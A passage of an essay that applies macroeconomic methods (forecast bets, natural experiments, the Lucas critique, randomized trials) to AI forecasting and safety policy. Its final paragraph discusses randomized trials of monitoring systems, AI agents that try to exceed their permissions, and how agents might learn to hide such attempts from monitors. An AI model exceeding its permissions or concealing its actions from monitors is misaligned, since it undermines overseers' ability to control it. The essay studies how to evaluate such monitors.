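Five or fewer should count against the AI Futures Project. Ten or more should count against Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI is much weaker at open-ended research than at tasks with easily checked answers. They have already acknowledged that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. But they could still argue that hospitals, courts and firms will adopt AI slowly, which this test doesn't measure.

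Both sides would need to rule out excuses in advance. They should agree on what counts as a deliberate slowdown, so that a 14-day wait before using a new model doesn't excuse a failed forecast but a halt lasting most of the year does. Companies should enter their best internal models, because otherwise anyone could claim that the superhuman researcher existed but was secret. The agents' budget should be close to what the original research cost. A similar agreement might have shortened the argument over Milton Friedman's inflation forecast, since monetarists would have had to choose their measure of money before the outcome was known.

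### Learning from different rules

Macroeconomists made their most reliable progress when they measured the effect of one policy change and then checked which models could reproduce it. Nakamura and Steinsson give the example of unemployment benefits, which the US government extended from 26 to as many as 99 weeks in some states during the Great Recession. Researchers compared unemployment across states with different benefits, used the results to set key parameters in a labor market model, and used the model to estimate the national effect.

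The nearest equivalent in AI would be to compare places or companies with different rules. A law might take effect earlier in one country than another, or require safety tests only for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Researchers could compare incidents before and after the law, or just above and below the threshold. As with central banks, they would have to check why the rules differed, since governments often tighten them after an accident.

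Comparisons between places will work less well for AI than for unemployment benefits, because companies sell the same models almost everywhere. Nakamura and Steinsson describe a similar problem with the fall in American house prices between 2006 and 2009. Firms that sell across the country did not cut more jobs in the areas where prices fell most, but the fall could still have reduced employment at those firms by lowering their customers' spending everywhere. If a safety law in California led a company to improve the model it sells worldwide, incidents might fall equally in California and Texas, and a comparison of the two would show no effect.

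Companies will also react to the rules themselves. *Macroeconomics, The Lucas Critique, Microfoundations, and Modeling in General*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, presents Lucas's argument to readers who work on AI safety, and the argument applies to limits on computing power. Such a limit gives companies a reason to build more capable models with less computing power. The limit would then change the relation between computing power and danger, and models just below it might become more dangerous than before.

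Trials inside companies would avoid most of these problems. A company could assign a new monitoring system at random to half of its agents' tasks and count how many agents in each half tried to exceed their permissions. This would resemble the tax rebates that went out at random times, and it would measure the monitor's effect on current agents quite well, but the effect on later agents would remain uncertain. A monitor that catches 80 percent of attempts by clumsy agents may catch far fewer once agents learn to hide what they do, so companies would have to repeat the trial with each new model.
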